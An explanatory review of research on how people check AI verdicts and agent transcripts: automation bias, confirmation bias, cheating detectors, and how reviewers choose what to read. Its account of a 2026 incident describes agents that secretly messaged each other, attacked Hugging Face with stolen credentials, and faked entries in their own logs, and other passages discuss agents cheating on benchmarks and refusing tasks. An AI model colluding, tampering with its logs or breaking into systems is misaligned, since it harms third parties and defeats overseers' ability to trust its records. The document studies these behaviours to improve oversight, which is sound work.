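In experiments published in 2008, psychologists in Berlin studied what people checked after an automated verdict. Participants supervised a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. If the aid reported a leak, for example, a participant could start the repair at once or first open the readings that would show whether there was one. The researchers knew which readings were needed to verify the diagnosis, so they could count how many each participant skipped.

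Researchers called insufficient checking *complacency* and following a false diagnosis a *commission error*, and they found a link between the two, though either can occur without the other. An operator who skips the readings will usually avoid an error because the aid is usually right, and one who opens them all can still discount what they show. Counting the readings an operator opened helps distinguish errors caused by not checking from errors caused by discounting the evidence.

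The number of readings an operator opens is a better measure of deference than of whether she looks for confirming evidence. If she opens only three of the five necessary readings, she has checked too little, but she has not obviously looked for support, because an unopened gauge doesn't favour either side.

Operators who had experienced the diagnostic aid's rare failures during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey studied a different kind of failure, in which the aid missed a fault altogether. Some of their 24 participants experienced such misses in training, while the others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced misses relied less on the alarm and overlooked fewer faults, but the experience did not make them check the diagnoses any better or keep them from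 following false ones. The group was small, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed. If the pattern holds for AI audits, a reviewer whose detector once missed a cheat may start to read unflagged transcripts but still accept the detector's flags without checking them.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias affects both experts and novices, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Training might still reduce the bias.

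Nobody can list in advance all the pages that would verify a legal answer, so researchers who study how people check such answers have mostly measured what people believed afterwards.

### Questioning the model itself

In *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied how people can check AI systems that know more than they do. In their first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first guess, questioned the language model GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. They knew the model was right most of the time but not always. It had correctly answered exactly three of each person's four questions when the researchers asked it directly.

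People were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have done better by copying the model, which scored 75%.

However, someone who always copies the model never finds an error. Each of the 192 people had one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, and 72 of them ended up right on it. On the other 576 questions, where the model's direct answer was right, the overall score of 71% implies that people ended up wrong or undecided about 100 times. Copying the model would therefore have produced more correct answers. For an auditor, though, these results are better than copying if missing an error is at least one and a half times as bad as doubting a correct answer.

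Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations to see what had gone right. In 20 of them, the model happened to support the correct answer this time. In another 12, checking seems to have played no part; for example, some people apparently clicked the opposite of what they meant. In the remaining 40, people noticed contradictions in the model's responses, worked out the answer from the information in them, or both.

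The model tended to stay consistent with its own mistakes, so the instructions suggested resetting the conversation and asking about a single fact from its earlier explanation. This is a good test because a model that invented the fact may not invent it again. But Recchia and colleagues point out that it would probably fail against a model that is consistently wrong or deceives competently.

Half the participants also read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer, before they began to question it. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but this difference was not reliable. They did clearly better than the others on the questions the model had got wrong, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. Reading both arguments also differs from seeking contrary evidence, because the researchers supplied the contrary argument.

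Half the participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus, and knowing this made no significant difference. They would earn it if GPT-3.5 improved by at least ten percentage points on other questions by imitating how they asked questions, but nobody earned it. The bonus rewarded participants for setting a good example rather than for answering correctly themselves, so the result is weak evidence about whether paying for accuracy helps.

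An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022) had more hopeful results: people working with a model beat both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on factual questions, people who ended up right had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. They suggest that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model. This would raise their scores even if they couldn't spot the model's mistakes, but it would stop working once the model knew everything they did. However, people may also have sent more messages about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern.

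### Twenty minutes on the web

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each spent several weeks working through 48 questions on law, surgery and translation into Lojban. For each question, they gave a first estimate, read an answer from GPT-4 with its reasoning, and gave a second estimate. They then searched online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and gave a final estimate. Half of the freelancers also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Ten more people, recruited separately, searched without seeing any AI answer.

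| What people had besides the web | Right answers, average | Standard deviation between people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4's answer | 74% | 4 points |
| GPT-4's answer and its research questions | 73% | 6 points |
| No help from AI | 73% | 12 points |

GPT-4 alone answered 75% of the questions correctly. The 106 freelancers spent roughly 1,700 hours searching and were no more accurate than if they had copied its answers.

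Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after the search, even when those answers were wrong, though their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but looking only for support would not by itself raise average confidence in wrong answers. In an invented example, a reviewer is 75% sure of the model's answer and looks for a page that supports it. She will find one 90% of the time if the answer is right and 60% of the time if it is wrong. If she weighs the result properly, finding a supporting page raises her confidence to 82%, and finding none lowers it to 43%. Across all the wrong answers she checks this way, her confidence falls to 66% on average.

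If she instead counts a supporting page as before but ignores a failure to find one, her average confidence in wrong answers rises to 79%. The freelancers' growing confidence therefore suggests that many of them misread what their searches had shown, whichever pages they chose. Alternatively, the pages themselves may have been misleading. GPT-4 learned from online text, and it may have got some questions wrong because the text that is easiest to find supports the wrong answer. The results of the ten people without AI on the twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong could have helped to settle this, but Recchia and colleagues give only those people's overall accuracy.

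The freelancers recorded their screens, so there is evidence of what they chose to read. The researchers turned recordings into text that listed the pages people visited and what was on them, and used 72 of these records to train another model to do research. They do not report classifying the searches by whether they were likely to support or overturn GPT-4's answer. One published extract concerns a question in which the two translations differ by a single word, *klaku* or *krixa*. The participant typed both words into one search and then opened the dictionary entry for *krixa*. Counting how often people looked up both words, and how often they looked up only the one in GPT-4's answer, would have directly measured how much people sought confirmation.

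A shorter version of the paper, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, quotes some participants on how they grew more confident in a wrong answer. One had struggled to understand a legal question and, after searching, leaned towards the AI's answer because "more often than not, AI is correct". Another found nothing that specifically disputed the answer and concluded that it must be right. A third relied on GPT-4's suggested research questions to look for a refutation, and checked each one because a single mismatch could show that the answer was wrong.

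For the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the research questions it suggested were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. On the translation question, for example, it suggested checking whether the opening words really meant "At the funeral, I". The check looked sensible, but both translations opened with those words, so it could reveal a flaw in both but couldn't help anyone choose between them.

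The instructions may also have influenced what people checked. The first 67 freelancers were told to spend any remaining time on claims in the AI's answer that they had not yet investigated. In the example of the house, a reviewer following this instruction would go back to the price and the handshake.

These 67 people received $17.50 a question whether or not they were right. Among them, those with GPT-4's research questions did slightly worse than those without (72% against 74%). The other 39 joined later and could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer. For them, the research questions made no clear difference, and confidence in wrong answers still rose after the search. They also had different instructions about how to use their time, and the researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the bonus.

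Scores varied much more among the ten people who worked without AI than among the 106 who saw GPT-4's answers. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone who saw the answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%, lower than nearly everyone who did. Deference to GPT-4 would produce this contrast, since people who all copy its answers get the same score. But the group without AI was small and not randomly assigned, so we can't conclude that seeing the answers held good searchers back.

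The 2026 version makes narrower claims than the first and warns that the bias may be weaker among expert judges or where answers are easier to check. Both models are also several years old, and the researchers chose the questions so that a quarter of the models' answers would be wrong. With a model that makes fewer mistakes, deferring to it would be right more often, and reviewers would have fewer chances to learn that deferring can fail.

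### When the evidence is one click away

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, recorded whether people opened the evidence behind an AI verdict. They showed 208 people eight factual claims, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI system labelled each claim true or false and stated how certain it was. Half the labels were wrong. Two documents the system had used were hidden behind boxes on the same page, and participants could open either, both or neither. They had five minutes to decide whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research.

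All but three participants opened at least one document, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, AI answers came with links to outside pages, and people clicked them only 10% to 28% of the time, or about 7% for health questions. Having the documents on the same page probably made a large difference, but this task was also explicitly about checking claims, and some participants had explanations that quoted the documents.

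One group read an explanation of why the system had reached its verdict, another read an explanation of its level of certainty, and a third saw only the verdict and the level of certainty.

| | Verdict and certainty only | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People who opened every document | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Correct predictions they used | 73% | 76% | 71% |
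| Wrong predictions they used | 36% | 39% | 32% |

People with an explanation opened fewer documents but distinguished right predictions from wrong ones about as well, so the explanation seems to have replaced some of their reading. This result may depend on the quality of the explanations, which quoted the evidence and which the researchers had edited. An agent's unedited account of its own run could be a much worse substitute.

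Every group could open the documents, so the experiment doesn't show how much opening them improved people's decisions. Warren and colleagues also don't report when people opened the documents or in what order. The order would be particularly informative for people who read an explanation, because the explanation described what the documents contained. For those who opened only one, it would be useful to know whether they chose the one that supported the verdict or the one that counted against it. People without an explanation knew much less about the documents, so their clicks are a sign that they were checking the verdict but not that they were trying to confirm it.

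Both documents came from the system's own input, so checking them could reveal that the system had misread its evidence, but not what was missing from that evidence. The engineers' incomplete cost reports had the same limitation.

Participants who trusted the AI more said that they relied less on the documents (a correlation of −0.29) and more on the explanations (0.26). This fits deference, but the researchers measured trust at the end. People who found mistakes in the documents may have lost trust as a result. (Trust also went with using the AI's predictions, with a correlation of 0.43. The paper then gives negative correlations for the same relation within all three groups, which can't be right when the groups differed so little. Those figures average −0.29, so they probably belong to trust and the use of evidence.)

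The question people are asked also affects what they inspect. In a pilot, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true and set no time limit. People often read the documents and ignored the AI's output. The researchers then asked whether to use the AI's prediction instead, and added a time limit, so that participants would pay more attention to the AI. A lead auditor makes a similar choice when deciding whether to ask a colleague "Did the agent cheat?" or "Is this flag correct?"

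### Accepting or flagging an answer

In the largest of these experiments, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people saw tables from companies' reports on their greenhouse gas emissions, along with values that an AI had extracted from the tables. They could accept a value or flag it as wrong. The evidence was already in front of them, so the experiment measured their verdicts rather than which evidence they selected. Someone who accepted a wrong value may have looked at the wrong row, misread the right one or not looked at the table at all.

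The researchers varied three things. For some participants, the AI's suggestions in the first three tables were all correct, and for others they all contained errors. Some participants had to type in the right value whenever they flagged a wrong one. Some could earn a bonus for high accuracy.

Neither the bonus nor the AI's early record had a meaningful effect. The early record should have mattered if people defer to a system because they have seen it do well, but three tables may be too few to change the opinions participants seem to have already held. Some participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier, and these attitudes predicted performance better than anything else the researchers measured. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, so they were not simply flagging everything. People who favoured automation accepted more wrong values,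 which again looks like deference, but sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways, such as how carefully they read tables.

Having to type the correct value made people flag fewer values and accept more wrong ones. They may have noticed errors and let them go to avoid the typing, or they may have looked less carefully because finding an error would mean more work. Eye tracking could tell these apart. If people who had to type looked at the relevant cell as often as the others did, the requirement changed what they reported; if they looked less often, it changed how they searched. Software for reviewing transcripts can create the same imbalance in effort if passing a run takes one click and flagging it requires a written justification.

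## How do reviewers of AI agent logs pick what to read?

People who review thousands of agent transcripts usually start with a surprising score, an unusually short run or a detector's flag, rather than a random transcript. Each of these suggests a verdict before they read anything. Evaluators have published guides to this work and accounts of a few real searches. These describe how a team narrows down its material, but contain little about what a reviewer opens after reaching a verdict.

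### The first batch

Dubois and colleagues, who include staff of the British and American institutes, advise researchers to read some transcripts themselves before building a detector, and warn that people are often tempted to skip this step. Reviewers can pick transcripts at random or by some feature of the run. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, a shorter version of this advice, mentions transcript length and whether the agent passed. Dubois and colleagues' full guide adds runs that barely passed or failed, tasks where scores varied widely between attempts, runs that hit a limit or a tool error, and successes with suspiciously few steps.

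Some of these choices are good tests of a first verdict. A reviewer who believes a high score is genuine can check successes that took very few steps, since these are likely places to find a shortcut. If she believes a low score shows a lack of skill, she should look at failures that had another possible cause. In the AI Security Institute's study of hacking puzzles, one agent refused to comply in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's detector for policy violations in 30%. A pass rate doesn't distinguish these attempts from ones where the agent tried but lacked the skill.

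Dubois and colleagues suggest reading only the start and end of some transcripts in order to cover more of them. This saves a lot of time, but a reviewer who skips the middle will miss most of what the agent did, and the end usually contains the agent's own account of the run.

The guide also describes one investigation from the first suspicion onwards. A model had scored unexpectedly low on a set of hacking puzzles. The researchers looked at transcripts picked out by keywords and found low-scoring runs in which the agent had declined a step as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. They then searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found only a few cases because models also used other words to refuse, so the researchers had a language model classify whole transcripts instead. While checking its labels, they noticed agents that had given up and called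 the puzzle unsolvable, and they widened their definition of refusal to include these cases.

The keyword search was a positive test that could find only refusals phrased as the researchers expected, and reading more transcripts corrected that. The wider definition is more debatable, because an agent that calls a puzzle unsolvable may be avoiding the work or may be unable to solve it. Counting every such run as a refusal favours the researchers' first explanation of the low score. The guide suggests rerunning the model on tasks it refused, which would be a fair test here. If the agent still fails when it keeps trying, refusal wasn't the main problem.

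### Which mistakes matter

Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators to settle the aim of a log analysis before they start, because the aim determines the burden of proof. Their example is a search for coding agents that delete a database. Such deletions are rare and a person can easily check each reported case, so a false alarm takes little time to rule out, but a missed deletion may leave a dangerous agent in use. The evaluator should therefore accept many false alarms to avoid misses.

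False flags and missed cheats both matter when a reviewer wants to compare models or explain a score. Suppose two models each cheat in 100 runs. One writes its plans openly, and the detector catches 90 of its cheats. The other is less open, and the detector catches 30. Reviewers who check only the flagged runs will report that the first model cheats three times as often, even though every case they report is real.

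Kirgis and colleagues applied their advice to a benchmark in which agents act as airline customer service staff, to find out whether faulty tasks were lowering scores. To develop their criteria, they looked for tasks that agents solved less than 5% of the time and on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. The second sign is especially informative because better agents should do better on a task that is merely hard, but an agent that correctly follows the airline's policy will fail a task whose answer key contradicts that policy.

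Two language models then judged the transcripts. The researchers checked the tasks by hand and concluded that 25 of the 50 were faulty.

| Judge | Tasks flagged | Faulty tasks caught (of 25) | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 9 |
| Either model | 39 | 25 | 14 |

The models raised many false alarms and missed almost nothing, which is a good balance for a search that ends with a human check. One might worry that the researchers found no faults among the 11 unflagged tasks because they expected none there. But a team at Amazon had separately checked the same benchmark by hand, and all 24 tasks it considered faulty were among the 39 too. (The two teams still disagreed about nine tasks, so the human verdicts are not a perfect standard.)

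The search was one-sided in another way, because the models were instructed to stop if the agent had passed and so could flag only faults that made scores too low. With the 25 tasks removed, the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. That answers the researchers' question, but to judge whether the benchmark was fair overall, someone would also have to read successful runs, in case other faults had let agents pass when they shouldn't have.

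### A verdict with a page number

*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), from the American centre CAISI, describes how three language models check each transcript for cheating. The models are given a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, examples of what does and doesn't count, and information about the intended solution. When a model flags cheating, the reviewer also receives its confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI reported detections with an average confidence of at least 5. Averaging reduces false alarms from a single model, but it can also discard a correct warning. If one model gives a real cheat a 9 and the others give it 3 and 2, the average is 4.7.

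While it was still developing the tool, however, the centre preferred false alarms to missed cheating. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, starting with "overzealous" model reviewers was useful because people could remove false alarms later but might never learn of a kind of cheating that the models overlooked. For example, the models could flag every internet search, or every successful solution that differed from the expected one. People then read the flagged cases and refined the criteria. Where the models disagreed, the centre checked for unclear rules.

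The message numbers surely save reviewers time, but they also take the reviewer straight to the passage that led to the flag, which is the evidence most likely to confirm it. Suppose a tool flags an agent for looking up a puzzle's solution online at message 42. The reviewer opens message 42 and finds the search. To decide whether the agent broke a rule, she also has to read its instructions, which are at the other end of the transcript. In one real case, CAISI discovered that it had never told agents working on a set of puzzles that they couldn't look up solutions online. After it clarified its rules, its tool raised fewer false alarms.

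A flag gives the reviewer a verdict, a reason to believe it and a place to look. She gets nothing comparable for an unflagged transcript, so if the detector has wrongly passed a run, she has to find the mistake without help. Dubois and colleagues recommend that people checking a detector ideally not see its output.

### What flagged runs leave out

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain cheating. A detector catches 70 of these and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 honest transcripts, or 495. Reviewers who read all 565 flagged transcripts and judge each one correctly will find that about seven in eight flags are false. They may well conclude that the detector is too sensitive and ask for one that flags fewer transcripts. They cannot learn from the flagged transcripts alone that the detector also missed 30 that contain cheating.

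To find out, they have to read some of the 9,435 unflagged runs. If they choose *n* of these at random, then

chance of including at least one missed cheat ≈ 1 − (1 − *n* / 9,435)<sup>30</sup>

If reviewers read 100 random runs, the chance of finding at least one missed cheat is about 27%. They would need to read about 900 for a 95% chance. Finding none in 100 runs is therefore weak evidence that the detector works. Even if it had missed 280 cheats, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about one time in twenty.

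Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling unflagged runs, and their other suggestions can make this more efficient. For example, if 500 of the unflagged runs are successes with suspiciously few steps, and 15 of the 30 missed cheats are among them, a random sample of 100 from those 500 has a 97% chance of including at least one cheat. Reviewers could also set the detector to flag more runs, so that it catches, say, 95 cheats but wrongly flags 20% of the honest runs.

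| What reviewers read | Transcripts | Cheats among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs flagged at the original setting | 565 | 70 |
| Random unflagged runs | 100 | 0.3 on average |
| Unflagged successes with suspiciously few steps | 100 | 3 on average |
| Runs flagged at the lenient setting | 2,075 | 95 |

The lenient setting flags 1,510 more transcripts, including 25 cheats, or about 60 transcripts for each extra cheat. Reading unflagged runs at random would take about 315 transcripts per cheat, which makes it the worst of these methods for finding more cheats.

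It is still worth doing because it is the only method that gives a fair estimate of how many cheats remain. The short successes can't show how often agents cheat in long runs, and a lenient detector may miss the same cheats as a strict one. The guide also suggests comparing several detectors and reading the runs on which they disagree. This finds cases that one detector catches and another misses, but not those that all of them miss.

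### 70,000 messages and six days

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research, work at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually open account of how they chose their evidence.

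The reviewers had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and eventually about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. OpenAI made the first selection, supplying about 285 transcripts it had found by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face. Reviewers who read a set chosen this way will see a lot of hacking, but they can't tell how much other relevant activity the search missed.

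The investigators checked how complete their set of transcripts was by taking 100 random messages from the board and trying to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of these. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and traced six. It also repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. The transcripts evidently contained only a minority of the activity the investigators wanted to understand.

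This is what reviewers of flagged runs need and seldom have, a second record that doesn't depend on how someone chose the transcripts.

OpenAI then searched for any agent that had used the main board during the incident and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. When the investigators repeated their check with the larger collection, they could link 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in it. However, the search and the check both relied on the main board, so they would have missed an agent that had communicated only elsewhere. The investigators looked separately for other channels and found several, which they think carried a small minority of the relevant communication.

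The broader material changed how the reviewers understood the incident. They had assumed that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. The extra days may have helped as much as the extra transcripts, but the mistake shows how a team can misread a message when it lacks context.

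Nobody could read all this in six days, so language models selected most of what the investigators saw. In each of twelve sweeps, GPT-5.6 Sol searched every transcript for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. It listed the most relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, looked further into some of the transcripts and wrote reports. The investigators themselves read many board messages and parts of many transcripts. AI agents had pointed out most of these parts, OpenAI's researchers had suggested some, and the investigators chose others at random. They didn't have time to read much of the analysis from several of the sweeps.

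A few verified transcripts are enough to show that agents knowingly attacked Hugging Face. METR also reports that no agent tried to alert a human, but that claim is only as reliable as the sweep used to look for such attempts. The sweep found between three and six agents that briefly considered alerting a human and none that did.

An early sweep for deception missed that some agents had faked entries in their own transcripts by running a different command from the one the log showed. The investigators came across examples while following up the sweep's results, added a sweep for tampering, and found at least 96 cases. The new sweep also missed several, including one by the agent that had started the message board. All the cases they found were small tests, but more skilful tampering would also have been harder to find.

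The AI agents' reports also influenced how the investigators understood what they read. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The AI-written report did not make clear that the agent was being deceptive. The investigators asked a second AI agent to review the case, and its review suggested that the first report might have overstated the problem. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, described the AI analysis as "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. A second opinion from the same kind of model can repeat the first one's errors, much as a larger sample of the engineers' faulty cost reports would contain the same faults.

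OpenAI also decided which events the investigators could examine. The agreed period ended on 13 July, so they did not study how agents later compromised more of OpenAI's own systems. Random sampling within the agreed period could not include those later events.

### The choice that nobody recorded

METR's check on the first 285 transcripts is the clearest case in these documents of auditors looking for evidence that could overturn their early view. They had already drafted a report when they began tracing messages, which showed that they might be missing important events. But this was a team's decision about which material to request in an extraordinary case. METR doesn't report what each investigator believed before opening a particular transcript, or what they opened next.

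The guides and CAISI's account don't report this either. They describe how to narrow down a collection of logs and check a detector, but contain no measurements of individual reviewers. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that much of what evaluators know about log analysis comes from informal experiments and anecdotes. They list nine open questions, such as how to score transcripts and how large a validation sample should be. None is about how people choose what to read, or how a detector's verdict affects that choice.

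None of these documents contains direct evidence on whether professional AI auditors favour material that supports their first verdict. An evaluator could collect this data during ordinary work by having reviewers enter a provisional verdict, then recording what was on their screen and which transcript or message they opened next.

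## Does wanting to be right lead reviewers to contrary evidence?

Published guides to transcript review cover methods but not what the reviewer wants. When experimenters promised students money for a correct decision, the students asked for more evidence that they were already right. Wanting to be right may therefore not lead a reviewer to look at both sides, and paying her for correct verdicts may not help. People do turn to contrary evidence when they have a use for it, though the use may be to win an argument.

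### Motives in 91 studies

In 2009, Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, pooled 91 studies of selective exposure, with 300 separate groups and just under 8,000 people. The researchers measured the preference for information that agreed with a person's view as

d = (average choice of agreeing information − average choice of contrary information) / standard deviation

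The average was 0.36, a moderate preference. The researchers then checked whether this preference changed with people's motives. Commitment to a view, for example, should strengthen defence motivation, and a decision that affects one's own life should strengthen accuracy motivation. The table covers only studies that varied the factor themselves, which gives a cleaner comparison than one between separate studies.

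| Factor | *d* when high | *d* when low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commitment to the view | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Link between the issue and one's values | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Closed-mindedness | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Confidence in the view | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| Quality of the agreeing information | 0.55 | −0.01 |
| Quality of the contrary information | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Consequences for oneself | 0.22 | 0.28 |

The first three rows fit defence motivation well, although the figures for values and closed-mindedness come from only twelve groups each. Two other signs of defence were weaker. People who had just read something against their view did not reliably favour agreeing information more than people who had just read something for it (0.27 versus 0.16), and being able to change their decision made no clear difference.

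The last row matters most for the idea that a motivated reviewer is a balanced one. People with something to gain or lose favoured agreeing information about as much as people without. The preference for agreement was also stronger when the contrary information came from experts, even though someone who wants the truth should be especially keen to read a good expert who disagrees with her. However, studies that offered good contrary information nearly always offered good agreeing information too (the correlation was 0.96), so people may have been drawn to experts on their own side.

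Usefulness had a much larger effect. When agreeing information was more useful for what people had to do next, *d* was 0.54. When contrary information was more useful, *d* was −0.39, a clear preference for contrary information. Hart and colleagues treat this as an effect of accuracy motivation. But the −0.39 comes from only 11 groups, and their examples of such tasks are preparing for a debate and writing an essay against one's own view. A debater reads her opponent's arguments to rebut them, and may not be trying to find out whether they are right.

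In one of the pooled experiments, Lundgren and Prislin (1998) tried to create accuracy motivation directly, by telling people that their logic and reasoning were being tested. In the figures that Hart and colleagues list for the first study, these people leaned slightly towards contrary information (−0.18), but people who had received no special instruction also leaned that way (−0.26). The accuracy instruction therefore made little difference, although psychologists have cited the experiment as showing that accuracy motivation makes a search more balanced. People given a reason to defend their view did search differently, leaning towards information that agreed with it (0.42).

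The result for confidence conflicts with the dot experiments, in which people looked longer at the patch they had chosen when they were surer of it. Some of the pooled studies lowered people's confidence by telling them they were bad at such judgments, which gives them something to defend. The dot experiments did not do this. Schweiger and Cress (2019), in *How Confidence in Prior Attitudes, Social Tag Popularity, and Source Credibility*, found the same pattern as Hart and colleagues among 226 Germans choosing blog posts about treatments for depression. Those less confident in their arguments chose more posts that matched their attitudes. But the researchers had tried to raise and lower confidence and failed, so the less confident people may also have differed in other ways.

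### A reward for the right decision

*The Path or the Goal?* (Jonas, Traut-Mattausch and colleagues, 2008) tested the effect of paying people for a correct decision. It asked 27 Munich students to imagine that they were managers choosing between two countries for an investment. After a preliminary decision, each student could request any of ten statements by economic experts. Some had learned that they would receive five marks (about $2.50) if their final decision was correct, and that the statements could help them find the correct answer.

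Without the reward, students requested about as many conflicting statements as supporting ones, but with it they requested twice as many supporting ones. A later experiment with a three-euro reward had a similar result.

| Average requests per student | Supporting | Conflicting | Supporting share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment, no reward | 1.15 | 1.23 | 48% |
| Investment, reward for a correct decision | 2.00 | 1.00 | 67% |
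| Later experiment, no reward | 2.61 | 2.69 | 49% |
| Later experiment, reward for a correct decision | 3.47 | 2.00 | 63% |
| Choice of film, articles free | 2.20 | 1.67 | 57% |
| Choice of film, half a mark per article | 1.00 | 1.19 | 46% |
| Health insurance, no instruction | 2.81 | 1.31 | 68% |
| Health insurance, reminders of the decision | 3.80 | 1.16 | 77% |
| Health insurance, rating each statement | 2.27 | 1.73 | 57% |

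Jonas and colleagues accept that the students wanted to be right, but think the reward kept the decision in their minds and so made them more committed to it. In the later experiment, students with a reward reported more commitment, and the more committed students were, the more they favoured supporting information. The health insurance experiment tested the idea without money. Reminding students of their decision after every two statements increased the bias, and having them rate each statement's credibility, author and persuasiveness reduced it.

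The experiments were small. The later one also excluded 12 of its 42 students, six of them because they had changed their decision, and those six were the most likely to have taken contrary evidence seriously. With them included, the effect of the reward narrowly misses statistical significance. But an additional experiment with 81 students found the same effect.

Students who had to pay for articles requested fewer supporting ones and slightly fewer conflicting ones, so their search was more balanced but gave them no better chance of discovering a mistake. Asking for reasons was more promising. In another experiment with 75 students, those who had to write down why they wanted each item requested slightly more conflicting items than supporting ones, while the others showed almost no preference.

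An auditor could react to a reward in the same way. Suppose the reviewer of the sorting function will receive $100 if her verdict proves correct. She thinks the run was clean, and the money now depends on that, so she keeps asking herself whether it was. She can find an answer in the agent's longer summary. Sincerely wanting to be right doesn't tell her which file would look different if she were wrong. The students' task was easier because the statements were labelled, but the reward still led them to favour supporting statements.

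A reward can lead people to inspect more evidence without making their selection more balanced. In the experiment with 81 students, a reward raised the average number of requests from 1.95 to 3.40. Bonuses for accuracy had no clear benefit in the experiments on checking AI answers, but those experiments did not measure which side's evidence people inspected.

### What the boss and the client want

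Professionals usually have to justify their verdicts to someone, and they often know what that person would like to hear. In *Accountability Demands and the Auditor's Evidence Search Strategy* (Turner, 2001), auditors judged whether a client's customers were likely to pay their debts. One group knew that their reviewer disliked auditors spending time looking for evidence against the client's explanations. A second group knew that their reviewer worried about auditors accepting those explanations too readily, and a third knew nothing about the reviewer's views.

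Auditors with the trusting reviewer examined fewer items than the other two groups and kept more closely to evidence that the client's explanation had suggested. Those who didn't know the reviewer's views generally behaved as if he were sceptical. An auditor who has to justify herself may therefore inspect more or less than usual, depending on who reviews her work. Auditors who had to settle on an action also examined fewer items, and spent less time on each, than those who only had to give a judgment.

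An auditor who follows up the client's explanation is running a positive test, but isn't necessarily looking for support. If the client says that a customer paid last week, the bank statement could show that the customer didn't, though it won't reveal a problem that the explanation doesn't mention.

Clients can influence a search too. Cloyd and Spilker (1999) studied tax professionals looking for court decisions relevant to a client's case, and found that their searches favoured the position the client wanted. *The Effects of Supervisory Advice on Tax Professionals’ Information Search Behaviors* (Cloyd, Spilker and Wood, 2012) describes a later experiment with 83 experienced tax professionals, which varied the client's preference and the supervisor's initial belief. The results generally supported the researchers' predictions when the client had made a loss, but not when the client had made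 a gain. Professionals whose searches were more biased thought the evidence for the client's position was stronger, and those who thought the evidence was stronger recommended the position more strongly.

Auditors might resist this pull better than tax professionals, because auditors are supposed to be independent while tax professionals are supposed to advocate for their clients. *The Role Of Client Advocacy In The Development Of Tax Professionals' Advice* describes earlier findings on the advocate's role as mixed even among tax professionals.

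### Interest in the work

Zhou's (2018) Emory University dissertation, *Counteracting the Directional Influence of Incentives on Auditor Judgment*, compared two possible remedies for such pressure. In the experiment, 149 auditors with about four years' experience judged whether a client's forecast of 7.8% revenue growth was reasonable. The client needed the forecast to show that a business it had bought was still worth the amount recorded in the client's accounts. After a preliminary assessment, the auditors could open any of 14 items with titles such as "Strong sales in early FY 2016" and "Intensified market competition". Six favoured the forecast, six counted against it and two were neutral.

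Beforehand, some auditors read that their firm was worried about costly investigations of explanations other than the client's. The others read that the firm was worried about auditors accepting the client's explanations uncritically. Zhou calls this stated concern an incentive, although no money depended on it.

Some auditors in each group had first ranked reasons for liking their job, such as learning or curiosity. This was meant to bring to mind *intrinsic motivation*, the wish to do something for its own sake. Others learned that they would have to write a memo justifying how they reached their verdict, and that someone would evaluate it against auditing standards. The rest were given neither the ranking task nor the memo requirement.

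| Share of opened items that favoured the forecast (neutral items excluded) | Firm worried about costly investigations | Firm worried about uncritical acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither remedy | 37% | 37% |
| Reminded why they like their job | 30% | 44% |
| Had to justify their process | 48% | 37% |

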